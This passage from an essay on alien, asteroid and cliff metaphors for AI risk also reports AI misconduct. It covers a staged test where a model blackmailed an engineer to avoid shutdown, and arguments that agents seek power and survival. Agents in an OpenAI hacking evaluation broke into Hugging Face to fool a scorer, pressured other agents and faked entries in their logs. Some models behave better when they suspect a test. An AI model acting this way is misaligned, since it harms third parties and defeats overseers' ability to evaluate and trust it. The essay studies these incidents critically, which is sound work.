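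At the end of the essay, Rosenberg returns to the alien comparison and suggests that people would prepare more urgently if they imagined a fleet of ships that will reach Earth in 20 or 30 years. He proposes regulating AI that monitors and manipulates the public, and keeping humans involved in important decisions. These are reasonable precautions against advertisers and careless managers, but it is harder to see how they would stop a species that knows everything about us, especially as he also says that nobody has ever contained an innovation.

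Geoffrey Hinton went further in The Spectator's *We may be history* (2023), an interview he gave as he was leaving Google. He said it was as if aliens had already landed and people hadn't quite realised "because they speak very good English". His comparison leaves out the advance warning that people ignore in the 2014 article. Instead, people already talk to the aliens every day without seeing what they are.

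In 2025 he put the aliens back in space, asking people to imagine that a telescope had spotted an alien fleet on its way to Earth. He added, "We're constructing these aliens." The telescope improves on the message in one respect, because the warning comes from human observers, as warnings about AI do. But a fleet sounds more like an invasion than a message does, so the image builds in an assumption about what the visitors want.

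Hinton described the aliens as having already landed in 2023, but as still on their way two years later. The English speakers are probably today's systems, and the fleet is probably the superintelligence that may follow. A third image he uses covers both. In Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), the transcript of an interview by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, he says that we are like someone with a very cute tiger cub who had better worry about what happens when it grows up. The cub is already in the house, and its owner chose to keep it. Its owner can also influence how it turns out, which isn't true of an invading fleet, so the image suits Hinton's proposal for an international effort to work out how to train AI to be benevolent. He wants the most powerful systems to be benevolent so that they can restrain malevolent ones, since he doesn't think humans will be able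 to.

Coxon said on ABC News in September 2026 that creating superintelligence is like summoning an alien species. In Life.ru's translation, he calls the comparison apt. In the translation by the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran, he says that people have made it before, and he may well have said both.

The word "summoning" changes the comparison by implying that the aliens would not come unless somebody called them. This fits what Coxon had written when he resigned. In the post that Axios quoted, he said that "no other human activity" was as dangerous, and Fortune quoted his charge that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He thinks the danger comes from what those companies are doing, and uses the aliens to describe what they might produce.

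### Why Hinton thinks people need the image

For nearly all of the 50 years he had worked on AI, Hinton assumed that the brain was better than his programs, which he thought were feeble imitations of it. He changed his mind because PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny. He told The Spectator that this shocked him, and he concluded that digital intelligence might be better than ours.

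Most people aren't alarmed by a machine that understands jokes. It is polite, helps with their homework and answers in their own language, so they treat it as a tool or as good company. A helpful assistant doesn't look dangerous the way an approaching asteroid does. Hinton compares AI to aliens to make listeners look again at something familiar and ask what produces its good English.

Hinton also suggests that people feel safe because they wrongly think AI has no mind. In *Living with Alien Beings*, the abstract for a lecture at MIT, he says he will speculate on why the public isn't more scared of an AI takeover. He then attacks the "crazy idea" that large language models are only "stochastic parrots", systems that string likely words together without understanding them, and rejects the idea that AI can't have subjective experience, emotions or genuine desires.

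Hinton says that most people have a completely wrong theory of what subjective experience is, although they use the words without trouble. He compares this to "horizontal" and "vertical", which everyone can use but most people misunderstand. A rod can be vertical in only one way, but a horizontal rod can point in any compass direction. If you threw a bundle of rods into the air and stopped them in midair, far more would be nearly horizontal than nearly vertical, which surprises people.

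Hinton's argument doesn't show that AI has feelings, but it gives people a reason to be less sure either way. He may also be arguing for more than he needs to, because AI could be dangerous without feeling anything. Harris says that machines could treat us as we treat ants "whether they're conscious or not", and a chess program beats its opponents without enjoying it. Hinton's best defence is that many listeners assume an AI without feelings has no goals, so he has to address feelings before they will listen to the rest of his case.

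The rest of the argument is about goals. To be useful, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) must be able to set sub-goals, just as someone who wants to travel from Switzerland to North America has to get to an airport first. Hinton says that gaining power and staying in operation are sub-goals that help with almost any task, because a more powerful agent can do more and an agent that is switched off can't finish the job. An agent that is good at planning would work out these sub-goals without anyone programming them in.

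He adds "other things being equal", and often they aren't. A traveller who needs to catch a flight, for example, has no reason to take over the airline. For a small job with a deadline, gaining power takes more time and trouble than it saves. The argument is much stronger for an agent with ambitious goals and years to pursue them, and people would want a superintelligence for goals of that kind.

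Hinton's example of a system that protects itself is a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He told Thompson that nobody had trained it to do this, and that it had picked up the idea from text on the internet. He seems to mean a test in which Anthropic gave a model the emails of an invented company, so no real engineer was in danger. The test shows that a model can choose blackmail when given the opportunity, but it is little evidence of how often one would do so in actual use. The break-ins that Samuel Marks described are more worrying because the companies involved were real.

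In the Spectator interview, Hinton described a second way the same danger could arise, through evolution. If several AGIs compete, the one that makes the most copies of itself will win, and being nice to humans may not help it do so. This could happen if AI systems controlled their own copying. At present, companies decide which models to copy, and they mostly copy the ones that customers like.

Hinton also asked his interviewer to name something more intelligent that is controlled by something less intelligent. He could think of only one example, a mother and her baby. The baby gets its way because evolution has made its crying unbearable to her and because she cares about its welfare. Hinton expects the difference in intelligence between AI and us to be much larger than the one between mother and baby. He means the example to be discouraging, but it suggests that the weaker party can do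 well if the stronger one cares about it.

People seem curious about whether we are creating alien beings. Hinton's lecture on the question at MIT in May 2026 had standing room only, according to MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026).

### What "alien" can mean

Part of the comparison's appeal is that "alien" can suggest at once that AI will be more capable than us, that its motives will differ from ours, and that we will find it hard to understand. These traits don't have to go together. A conquering army may be far more capable than the people it conquers and still have motives they understand, while an octopus is hard to understand but poses little threat to people.

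The speakers lean on different meanings:

| Speaker | More capable than us | Different in motives | Hard to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and colleagues | Needed | Left open: the result could be very good or very bad | Not needed |
| Harris | Needed | A slight difference is enough | Helps: it would think too fast for us to follow |
| Russell, in the email | Needed | Left open | Not needed |
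| Rosenberg | Needed | Needed: its values will be "nothing like ours" | Needed: otherwise we would see past the friendly face |
| Hinton | Needed | Not needed: wanting power is familiar | Helps: we mistake good English for a mind like ours |
| Coxon | Needed | Unknown | Needed: this is what he finds frightening |

The alien comparison depends on AI becoming more capable than people, because a strange but weak visitor wouldn't call for much preparation. Hinton gives the most concrete reason to expect this. He told Thompson that people share what they know in sentences, which carry something like 100 bits of information each. Developers can run thousands of copies of the same AI model on different data, then average the changes each copy has made to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Copies of a model with a trillion weights can share trillions of bits this way. Much of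 that information is presumably redundant, so these figures overstate the gap, but people can't combine what they've learned this way.

It is harder to show that an AI's motives would differ from ours, but most of the speakers don't need to. Hinton explains the desire for power by describing a baby in a highchair who keeps dropping his spoon to make his mother pick it up. In Digital Watch's transcript, he says the blackmailing model learned to blackmail from what people had written. Both examples involve familiar human behavior, and the AI Hinton describes is dangerous because it wants some of the things we want and would be better at getting them.

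Coxon mainly fears a mind that we don't understand, and Vesti, a Russian news site, reports that he was thinking of its motives as well as its nature. Not understanding something is a poor reason on its own to fear it. Doctors still can't fully explain how general anaesthetics work, but patients accept them because long experience shows that they are safe when an expert gives them. Nobody has such experience with a superintelligence. If it is also more capable than its makers, their ignorance is dangerous, because they can neither check what it wants in advance nor rely on stopping it afterwards.

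How much a critic has to refute also depends on which of the three meanings is used. Showing that AI trained on human writing ends up with roughly human motives would answer Rosenberg, but Hinton could agree and be just as worried, because powerful people have often mistreated weaker ones.

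## The objection that both comparisons leave out the people building AI

Identifiable companies make AI, whereas nobody makes an asteroid and nobody on Earth sends for an alien fleet. Fortune (2025) reported in July that Meta had made a $14.3 billion deal with the data company Scale AI to bring in Scale AI's founder, Alexandr Wang, as head of its superintelligence project. Meta had also offered hundreds of millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google, Apple and Anthropic, and it was spending tens of billions more each year on infrastructure. People at Meta approved all of this and could have decided otherwise.

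The objection is that comparing AI to an asteroid strike or an alien arrival leaves out the people building it. The audience then mistakes a series of business decisions for an act of nature, and looks for ways to survive superintelligence instead of asking whether anyone should build it.

The people who make these comparisons know who builds AI. In his asteroid essay, Tegmark names the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and writes that the industry has proved incapable of regulating itself. But nobody builds an asteroid, so a listener who remembers only the asteroid will forget the companies.

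### How the builders disappear

Humans have no part in making an asteroid or an alien ship. Comparing AI to either one makes it seem to come from outside human affairs too, so people don't think to ask who is paying for AI.

The usual verbs make it easier to leave these people out. Asteroids and aliens arrive without anyone on Earth causing it, and "Superintelligence will arrive in 2030" likewise doesn't mention who builds it. A speaker who uses "build" in the active voice has to say who is doing the building, and once a company is named, people can ask who gave it permission.

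Still, someone who says "arrive" hasn't necessarily forgotten the builders. People say a new phone arrives in the shops on Friday, and they know it came from a factory. Optimists use the word too. In *The death of humanity*, the entrepreneur Stephen Messer (2026) accuses everyone who predicts humanity's death of selling something, and says a magical age is "actually arriving". He does no more than Tegmark to identify who is in charge of what is arriving.

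When superintelligence would arrive also depends partly on people's decisions, whereas an asteroid's orbit determines when it will hit, whatever anyone spends. A forecast that superintelligence is ten years away is partly a forecast of how much companies will invest and what governments will allow. Companies can also change their plans. Meta delayed the launch of its Muse model for months, which Wang presented as a safety measure in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026).

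People can deflect an asteroid, and they can defend themselves against aliens or prepare to welcome them, but these are all responses to a danger that already exists. With superintelligence, people have a simpler option that neither comparison includes, which is not to build it.

*Don't Look Up* answers this objection better than a plain asteroid comparison does, because AI executives can be compared to Isherwell, a businessman who gets the deflection mission cancelled so that he can mine the comet. But Isherwell only exploits a danger that somebody else discovered, and the comet would have been on its way without him.

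### Two chances multiplied together

A simple formula shows what goes missing:

**chance of catastrophe = chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance of catastrophe if they do**

In both comparisons, the asteroid or alien fleet already exists. Anyone who reasons about AI in the same way assumes that superintelligence is certain to be built. If a superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the risk is then 1 × 10% = 10%. If there is only an even chance that anyone will build one, the risk falls to 0.5 × 10% = 5%, even though a superintelligence would be just as dangerous once built.

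Making the machine twice as safe would also have cut the risk to 5 percent, and doing both would have cut it to 2.5 percent. So work on safety is just as valuable as the comparisons suggest, but someone who never questions the first number will overlook one of the two ways people could reduce the risk.

Some policies affect both numbers, occasionally in opposite directions:

| Policy | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe if they do |
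|---|---|---|
| A ban on developing it | Falls, if governments can enforce the ban | Could rise, if only reckless builders ignore the ban |
| A cap on computing power for training | Falls, or the date moves back | Changes little, unless researchers use the extra time |
| A temporary pause | Falls for any given date | Falls, if researchers learn how to make AI safer |
| Alignment research and safety tests | Could rise, if companies feel safer going ahead | Falls, if the research works |

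Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology.

Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. That is an estimate of the formula's whole product, so he has already allowed for the possibility that nobody builds a dangerous system in time. Halving it for that reason would count the same doubt twice. If he thought there was an even chance of such a system within the decade, he would have to put the chance of catastrophe, given that someone builds one, above 20 percent.

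The first number also matters to the companies' reasoning. A company that believes somebody will build superintelligence whatever it does has a respectable argument for building it first and more carefully. On that view, it can't change the first number, so it tries to improve the second. But if the first number is below 1, the company's spending and that of every rival that reasons the same way may be raising it.

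### Critics who doubt the danger

Some people who want to talk about the companies don't believe in the catastrophe. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. He describes a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks the public has learned to react like this because technology companies have spent years presenting their founders as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand.

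Ball says the real answer to the warnings is to challenge how the industry frames them rather than to argue over probabilities. That framing includes what he calls a capitalistic story, in which technical advance is "tantamount to an inevitable law of nature". In terms of the formula, he is complaining that the industry has set the first number at 1 and everyone else has accepted it.

That complaint is a good one, whether or not one shares his doubts about the danger. He is also right that someone can be excellent at building AI and poor at predicting what it will do to the world. He is less convincing when he suggests that the industry imposed the whole story. The industry may have used the story, but the earlier warnings he lists came from people outside it, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking, and the two leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

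The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx is more suspicious of the companies' motives. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, an essay for the news site Zeteo, Marx (2026) argues that tales of rogue AI and civilisational disaster generate press and impress potential investors. Marx sees the environmental harm caused by the companies themselves as the greater threat. That harm falls outside the formula, because data centres use power and water whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

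A story can be good for business and still be true, so knowing who profits from it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The story also isn't obviously good for business, since Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in the same month as Marx's essay. An executive who wanted only to excite investors would take a large risk by telling them the product might kill everyone. But Marx has good reason to be cautious about the asteroid comparison, because AI executives are selling the thing they warn about and astronomers are not.

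The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein also sees the danger in people, and says so more bluntly. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," she wrote, as Common Dreams reported. She also said there was no risk that superintelligence was coming.

Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, shows that it is possible to doubt superintelligence and still want companies to stop. Newport, a computer scientist, doesn't think that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He objects to one particular kind of agent, which companies:

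- equip with hacking tools and information;
- connect to a language model without its usual guardrails;
- allow to act with few or no safety checks;
- leave running for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision.

Newport denies that AI in general is "inexorably" getting harder to control. Engineers chose each of these features, so they can leave them out. He adds that Anthropic and OpenAI could give up such agents with essentially no effect on their projected revenue, but he offers no figures. A company that expects to sell agents able to work alone for days would surely disagree. His description is still more useful to a legislator than the asteroid comparison, because a law could address any of the features he lists.

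### Critics who accept the danger and reject the fatalism

Katja Grace, who helped run the survey behind Tegmark's figure of 10 percent, doesn't dismiss the danger as a marketing story. She wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) mainly for other people who worry about extinction. She thought they had given up on the obvious solution of slowing AI down.

Grace illustrates this with an invented conversation. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they had better design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. After fifteen years they find this too hard. Somebody asks whether they should try to stop the dangerous AI instead, and they reply that it would be delusional to think they could coordinate so many people. Grace asks why people who take on enormous difficulties in technical research won't consider political difficulties of a similar size. She doesn't claim that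 slowing AI would be easy.

She attributes this partly to people imagining technology as an inevitable path. She argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies", and that it neglects some very valuable ones. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even without an explicit agreement to avoid it. Progress could be slow even when nobody objected. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

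These examples refute the claim that every useful technology gets built as soon as it can be. They don't show that AI would be as easy to hold back, since it attracts tens of billions of dollars a year in spending and Fleming's mould did not. Whether rivals would all hold back is a harder question. A guest in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) took the same view as Grace, calling it "obviously not true" that people always build whatever promises profit and power.

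Grace also suspects that people thinking about AI risk have a bad habit of treating any force that isn't zero as unlimited. If a halt can't last forever, they treat it as worthless. This amounts to rounding the first number in the formula up to 1. Suppose that number is really 90 percent and the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is 10 percent. The risk is then 9 percent instead of 10. With eight billion people at risk, that one-point difference is 80 million lives on average.

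A delay can help even if somebody eventually builds superintelligence. Grace points out that each extra year gives researchers more time to work on safety, and that public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly. All of this could lower the second number. She tentatively guesses that some efforts to slow AI would be a good idea, but she mainly asks people to think about it before saying no.

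Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is far more pessimistic than Grace about what would happen after someone built a superintelligence. In an essay that Zeteo published the day before Marx's, he writes that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die. But he is less pessimistic about whether people can avoid building it. The title of his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the outcome conditional on someone building it. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas project, quotes Soares and Yudkowsky's statement that superintelligence doesn't exist yet and "its creation can still be prevented".

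His two views are consistent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence is 90 percent, a number invented here for illustration, and years of research reduce it by a third, to 60 percent. No sensible person would go ahead at those odds. Someone who expects research to achieve no more than that has to concentrate on the chance that superintelligence is built at all. Soares therefore asks the leading companies why, if they are so worried, they don't "just stop".

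People often confuse the two kinds of pessimism and call both "doom." A person can think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone and also that humanity has a good chance of never building it.

One weakness of the objection is that people can mention the builders and still be fatalistic. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who warns that superintelligence could become uncontrollable, told IBM's own magazine in *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* that with enough capital, data and "incentive misalignment", progress towards it is inevitable. The companies' money and motives are his reasons for thinking that nobody will stop. So the asteroid comparison isn't to blame for all the fatalism about AI, and only experiments on audiences can show whether it adds much.

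### Putting the builders back

Several people who use the comparisons have noticed the problem and tried to fix it. Tegmark, for example, switches from an asteroid to a cliff when he answers people who call superintelligence inevitable. The asteroid comparison is poorly suited to that answer, because an asteroid's impact really is inevitable without a deflection mission. He writes that humanity is racing towards the cliff, but "there's still time for us to slow down, change course and avoid falling off".

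Comparing AI to a cliff avoids most of the problems with comparing it to an asteroid. A cliff stays where it is, and people are in danger only because they are moving toward it. They will reach it later if they slow down, and never if they stop. The first number in the formula is therefore no longer 1.

But Tegmark's original argument depended on the asteroid. He asked people to respond to a warning from AI researchers as they would to the same warning from astronomers. The cliff loses that parallel, because people don't need experts to tell them where a cliff is. He also has to ask readers to agree that "the cliff actually exists", which his critics dispute. And the cliff brings people back into the comparison only as "humanity", as if everyone were steering together. Grace's complaint about careless uses of "we" in this debate applies here, because a few hundred executives, investors and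 officials are in a position to slow AI development and most people are not.

Tegmark has dropped the asteroid comparison by this point, and he was right to. He uses the asteroid to explain why a 10 percent chance of extinction deserves attention, and the cliff to explain what people can do about it. His readers might not notice the switch, especially as he ends the paragraph about the cliff with "Just look up!", which fits the asteroid better.

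He could have kept the asteroid comparison by making people responsible for the asteroid's approach. Imagine that a mining company is towing one towards Earth because its metals are worth trillions, and that half of all astronomers give it at least a 10 percent chance of hitting us. Everyone would still want urgent action, but almost everyone would start by telling the company to stop towing it, rather than by designing a rocket to deflect it. This version is less elegant and has no precedent in astronomy, but it would be a fairer comparison to AI.

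The alien comparison is easier to repair. When Hinton described an alien fleet on its way to Earth, he added that we are constructing the aliens ourselves. This puts the makers back in, but the image of an approaching fleet then fits less well. A telescope isn't much use for finding something being built on Earth, and the natural response would be to stop building it. Hinton instead proposes an international effort to train AI to be benevolent, which acts on the second number and doesn't ask the builders to stop.

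The tense matters too, because saying that we are constructing the aliens implies that the job isn't finished. Tom Krattenmaker wrote in *The alien invasion of our own making* (October 2026) that "we created the aliens ourselves" and were letting them take over without a fight. He includes the makers but treats their work as finished, which leaves only the choice between fighting and surrendering, as in the original invasion story.

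Coxon's verb, "summoning", does more to include the people building AI, because it implies that the first number depends entirely on what people choose. The word also suits his fear of a mind that its makers don't understand, since people in old stories who summon spirits rarely know what they will get. Newport uses the same verb as an accusation when he writes that AI companies hope to "summon the digital deity" of superintelligence.

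Its drawback is that it makes building AI sound like magic, which nobody could inspect. Governments can count chips, inspect data centres and find out which companies are training large models, and those are the places where they could intervene. Coxon made up for this drawback in his resignation post by naming OpenAI and Anthropic, but someone who heard only the line about aliens would have missed the names.

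The alien comparison still works after these changes because people use it mainly to suggest a mind that is more capable than ours and may want something different. Such a mind could come from a laboratory as easily as from another planet. People can also make this point without mentioning aliens. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, the host summarised Soares's argument as "we're creating things that have minds", which might be powerful and not have good intentions towards us, and Soares agreed that was the gist. An asteroid has no mind, so once it is no longer coming by itself, the comparison illustrates only the size of the disaster and the experts' warning.

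### "Superintelligence is arriving"

Alexandr Wang, whom Meta hired to lead its work on superintelligence, published a long post on X on 22 November 2026. He was responding to a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it for 167 years. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a report in Scientific American that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid.

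Wang runs one of the laboratories trying to build superintelligence, but he writes about it here as if it were coming from somewhere else. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, and in the next sentence he said that humanity's actions over the coming year would do much to decide what kind of world we end up with. Neither sentence mentions the companies building it. According to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he also said that the proof was completed with the help of "an alien mind that we don’t understand".

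Later in the post he attacks the assumption that this language encourages. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his complaint about "a particular form of lazy thinking within the AI industry", which holds that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem left is how to build it safely. He builds AI himself, and he is criticising his own colleagues for ignoring that people choose whether to build it.

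The two statements don't have to contradict each other. "Is arriving" can describe what will happen if nobody changes course. Wang describes a "default path" and says that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to take "meaningfully different actions". The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable", as ETV Bharat reported.

His technical argument supports this reading. He thinks models still lack specialised know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation rather than raw intelligence. If he is right, the companies can build superintelligence without solving any major scientific mystery, and whether it exists in a few years depends mainly on whether people like him keep building it.

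In comments reported by Common Dreams, the Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with the thrust of Wang's post but pointed out that Wang neither commits Meta to slowing down nor asks the government to make it do so. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models at once and the United States to negotiate a deal with China. The Free Press Journal noted that Wang doesn't say whether Meta's own approach is part of the default path.

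His follow-up was more specific, mentioning the delay to Muse and a voluntary safety accord that Meta and its rivals had signed. He also said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on every laboratory, including Meta's, to devote "the vast majority" of its computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. Doing this might well reduce the chance that the companies build a superintelligence soon. But "the vast majority" is imprecise, and a small share of a very large amount of computing power could still be enough to build one.

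Meta uses a different verb when it addresses customers. *The Future is for Everyone* talks about "delivering superintelligence to everyone" and describes a personal agent for each person. Meta may have something more modest in mind than Wang does, since Fortune found that its actual pitch in 2025 came down to personal AI in smart glasses. Even so, Meta presents superintelligence as its own product when it describes the benefits, while Wang's opening sentence about the danger doesn't mention a maker.

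Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also in the race, went further than Wang, writing on the same day that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. If that were true, it would be too late to ask whether anyone should build it. But a superintelligence has to outdo people at practically all intellectual work, and a single proof, however hard, doesn't show that an AI can do so.

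A small change would put the builders into Wang's opening: "Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals are trying to build superintelligence, and how they act over the next year will have great consequence." The prediction would be just as alarming, but readers would know whom to question. They could also ask Anthropic about the "alien mind" behind the proof, since Anthropic chose the data it learned from and trained it to behave as it does.

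## The objection that AI systems are not like aliens

Companies train models such as Claude mostly on human writing, then adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. Visitors from another planet would not have been shaped by either, so "alien" is an odd word for these models. Some critics think "mind" is wrong too. Others expect AI minds but regard them as our descendants, or point out that there will be a great many of them and that people can correct each one before releasing the next.

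### AI as a cultural technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues that people are wrong to see the models behind chatbots as intelligent agents. It compares the models to two kinds of older invention. Writing, print and internet search let people use what others have learned. Markets and bureaucracies condense scattered information so that millions of people can coordinate. For example, a buyer who has never seen a harvest can learn what she needs to know about it from the price alone.

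On this view, a large model does for text roughly what a market does for goods. It estimates which words tend to follow which in a huge body of human writing, then uses those estimates to produce more. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote, and on the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers.

Farrell and colleagues argue that using a chatbot feels like talking to somebody because people find large social mechanisms hard to think about and turn them into characters. They call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. A real agent, in their view, has to act on a changing world, revise its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and think up new goals. They say large models don't do this and that making them bigger won't help. They accept that some other artificial system might do it one day,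 since brains already do. Farrell and Shalizi repeated the argument in 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a category error to treat large models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

If Farrell and colleagues are right, it makes no sense to ask what an AI wants, as people might ask of an alien, because it doesn't want anything. It could still do harm, as relying on indexes and interest rates can, though they have no intentions either. Farrell and colleagues blame the financial crisis of 2008 on central banks reducing the economy to a few key variables and paying little attention to housing. They also say that thinking of AI as a cultural technology should make people expect larger effects from it, since print and markets helped to transform whole societies.

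Farrell and colleagues' account of where a model's knowledge comes from is hard to dispute, but their claim about agents has held up poorly. They wrote in 2025 that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into another company to find out how a test was being marked. Farrell and colleagues could reply that the models were only reproducing patterns from stories about hackers. They may be right, but the agents still broke into the company's servers.

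### Human speech without human goals

People who fear superintelligence reply instead that a machine can learn to talk like us without coming to want what we want. Rosenberg made this point with his friendly-faced alien. Yudkowsky and Soares argue it more fully in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They say that training rewards the right behaviour, which many different motives could produce. They compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, but it made them like sweetness rather than care about calories. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An AI trained to please people might likewise end up wanting something that coincided with pleasing people during training but no longer does afterwards.

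The comparison shows that this could happen, but not how often. Most people still eat real food and look after their children. Engineers can also examine and retrain a model, which evolution could never do with us. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a model's politeness is poor evidence of good intentions. To learn about its motives, researchers have to see what it does when it could gain by misbehaving, or look inside it, and in the summer of 2026 they did both.

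### What the Hugging Face agents were after

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and about 700 agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI and two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack on the same day in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

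*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had worked out how to produce any flag within hours, so they didn't need to get the answers from Hugging Face. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who hadn't used the intended weakness. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in their flags.

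Most of this behaviour is easy for people to understand. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would be useful and they liked helping their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Others recruited agents and pressured those with little budget left. One reacted to finding a shared message board with "We've found other agents!" Human writing is full of people who behave like this, so the incident supports Farrell and colleagues' account of where models get their habits.

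It is harder to understand why a pass mark mattered so much. A student cheats to get a degree and then a job. Nothing in the report suggests that the agents sought a pass mark as a step towards anything else, yet hundreds of them broke into a company to get one. Training may have taught them to chase scores, but the investigators' agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

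The agents also tried to hide what they had done. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained faked entries, all of them small tests. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a shorter summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They usually tried to deceive the scorer. This is reassuring about these agents, but the same tricks would work on a human reader.

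All of this depends on reasoning that the agents wrote down, and on an investigation with narrow terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack, to read them. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quoted a footnote about an agent that had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. The AI that summarised the episode failed to say plainly that this was malicious and deceptive. The agents' motives may be easy to understand once found, but investigators already need an AI to find them, and people have reason to doubt that AI's judgement.

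### Reading words a model doesn't say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a way to read some of what a model processes but does not write. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to use that word later. When the pattern is active, they can read the word even if the model never writes it.

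In one test, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" became active inside the model, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports many similar results, which show that the model uses these unwritten words to reach its answers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache see several close similarities to their own theory of how the human brain makes information available for conscious use.

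The method also bears on Coxon's remark that models know when people are testing them. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the kind of staged blackmail test that Hinton seems to have had in mind. The model never threatened anyone, but its patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed those and similar patterns, it sometimes resorted to blackmail. Its good behaviour may have depended partly on suspecting a test. We can understand this motive because people also slow down for speed cameras, but it is undesirable in a safety test.

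These results make the model look less foreign, but the method was likely to produce that impression because it looks for patterns tied to words. It would have missed any concept that people have no word for, and it has trouble with concepts that take more than one word. The patterns it can read account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one, Claude said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in fluent Spanish when asked, so the method can't read whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish.

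On the other hand, most of that hidden work may be routine. When the researchers removed the readable patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled facts, but it almost lost its ability to reason in several steps. A plot against its makers would presumably require such reasoning, so if later models are built the same way, at least part of the plot should be readable in words. Whether they will be built the same way is very uncertain, since developers often change their designs.

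### Descendants instead of strangers

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks AIs are more like our descendants than like aliens. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he guesses that recent advances have triggered a primal fear of the "other", leading many people to seriously compare future AI to a hostile alien invasion. He argues that we evolved this fear to protect us from rivals who live alongside us, but that we also evolved to favour our descendants, even very different ones. AIs that match human abilities will be our descendants, he says, so fearing them for their strangeness is an evolutionary mistake.

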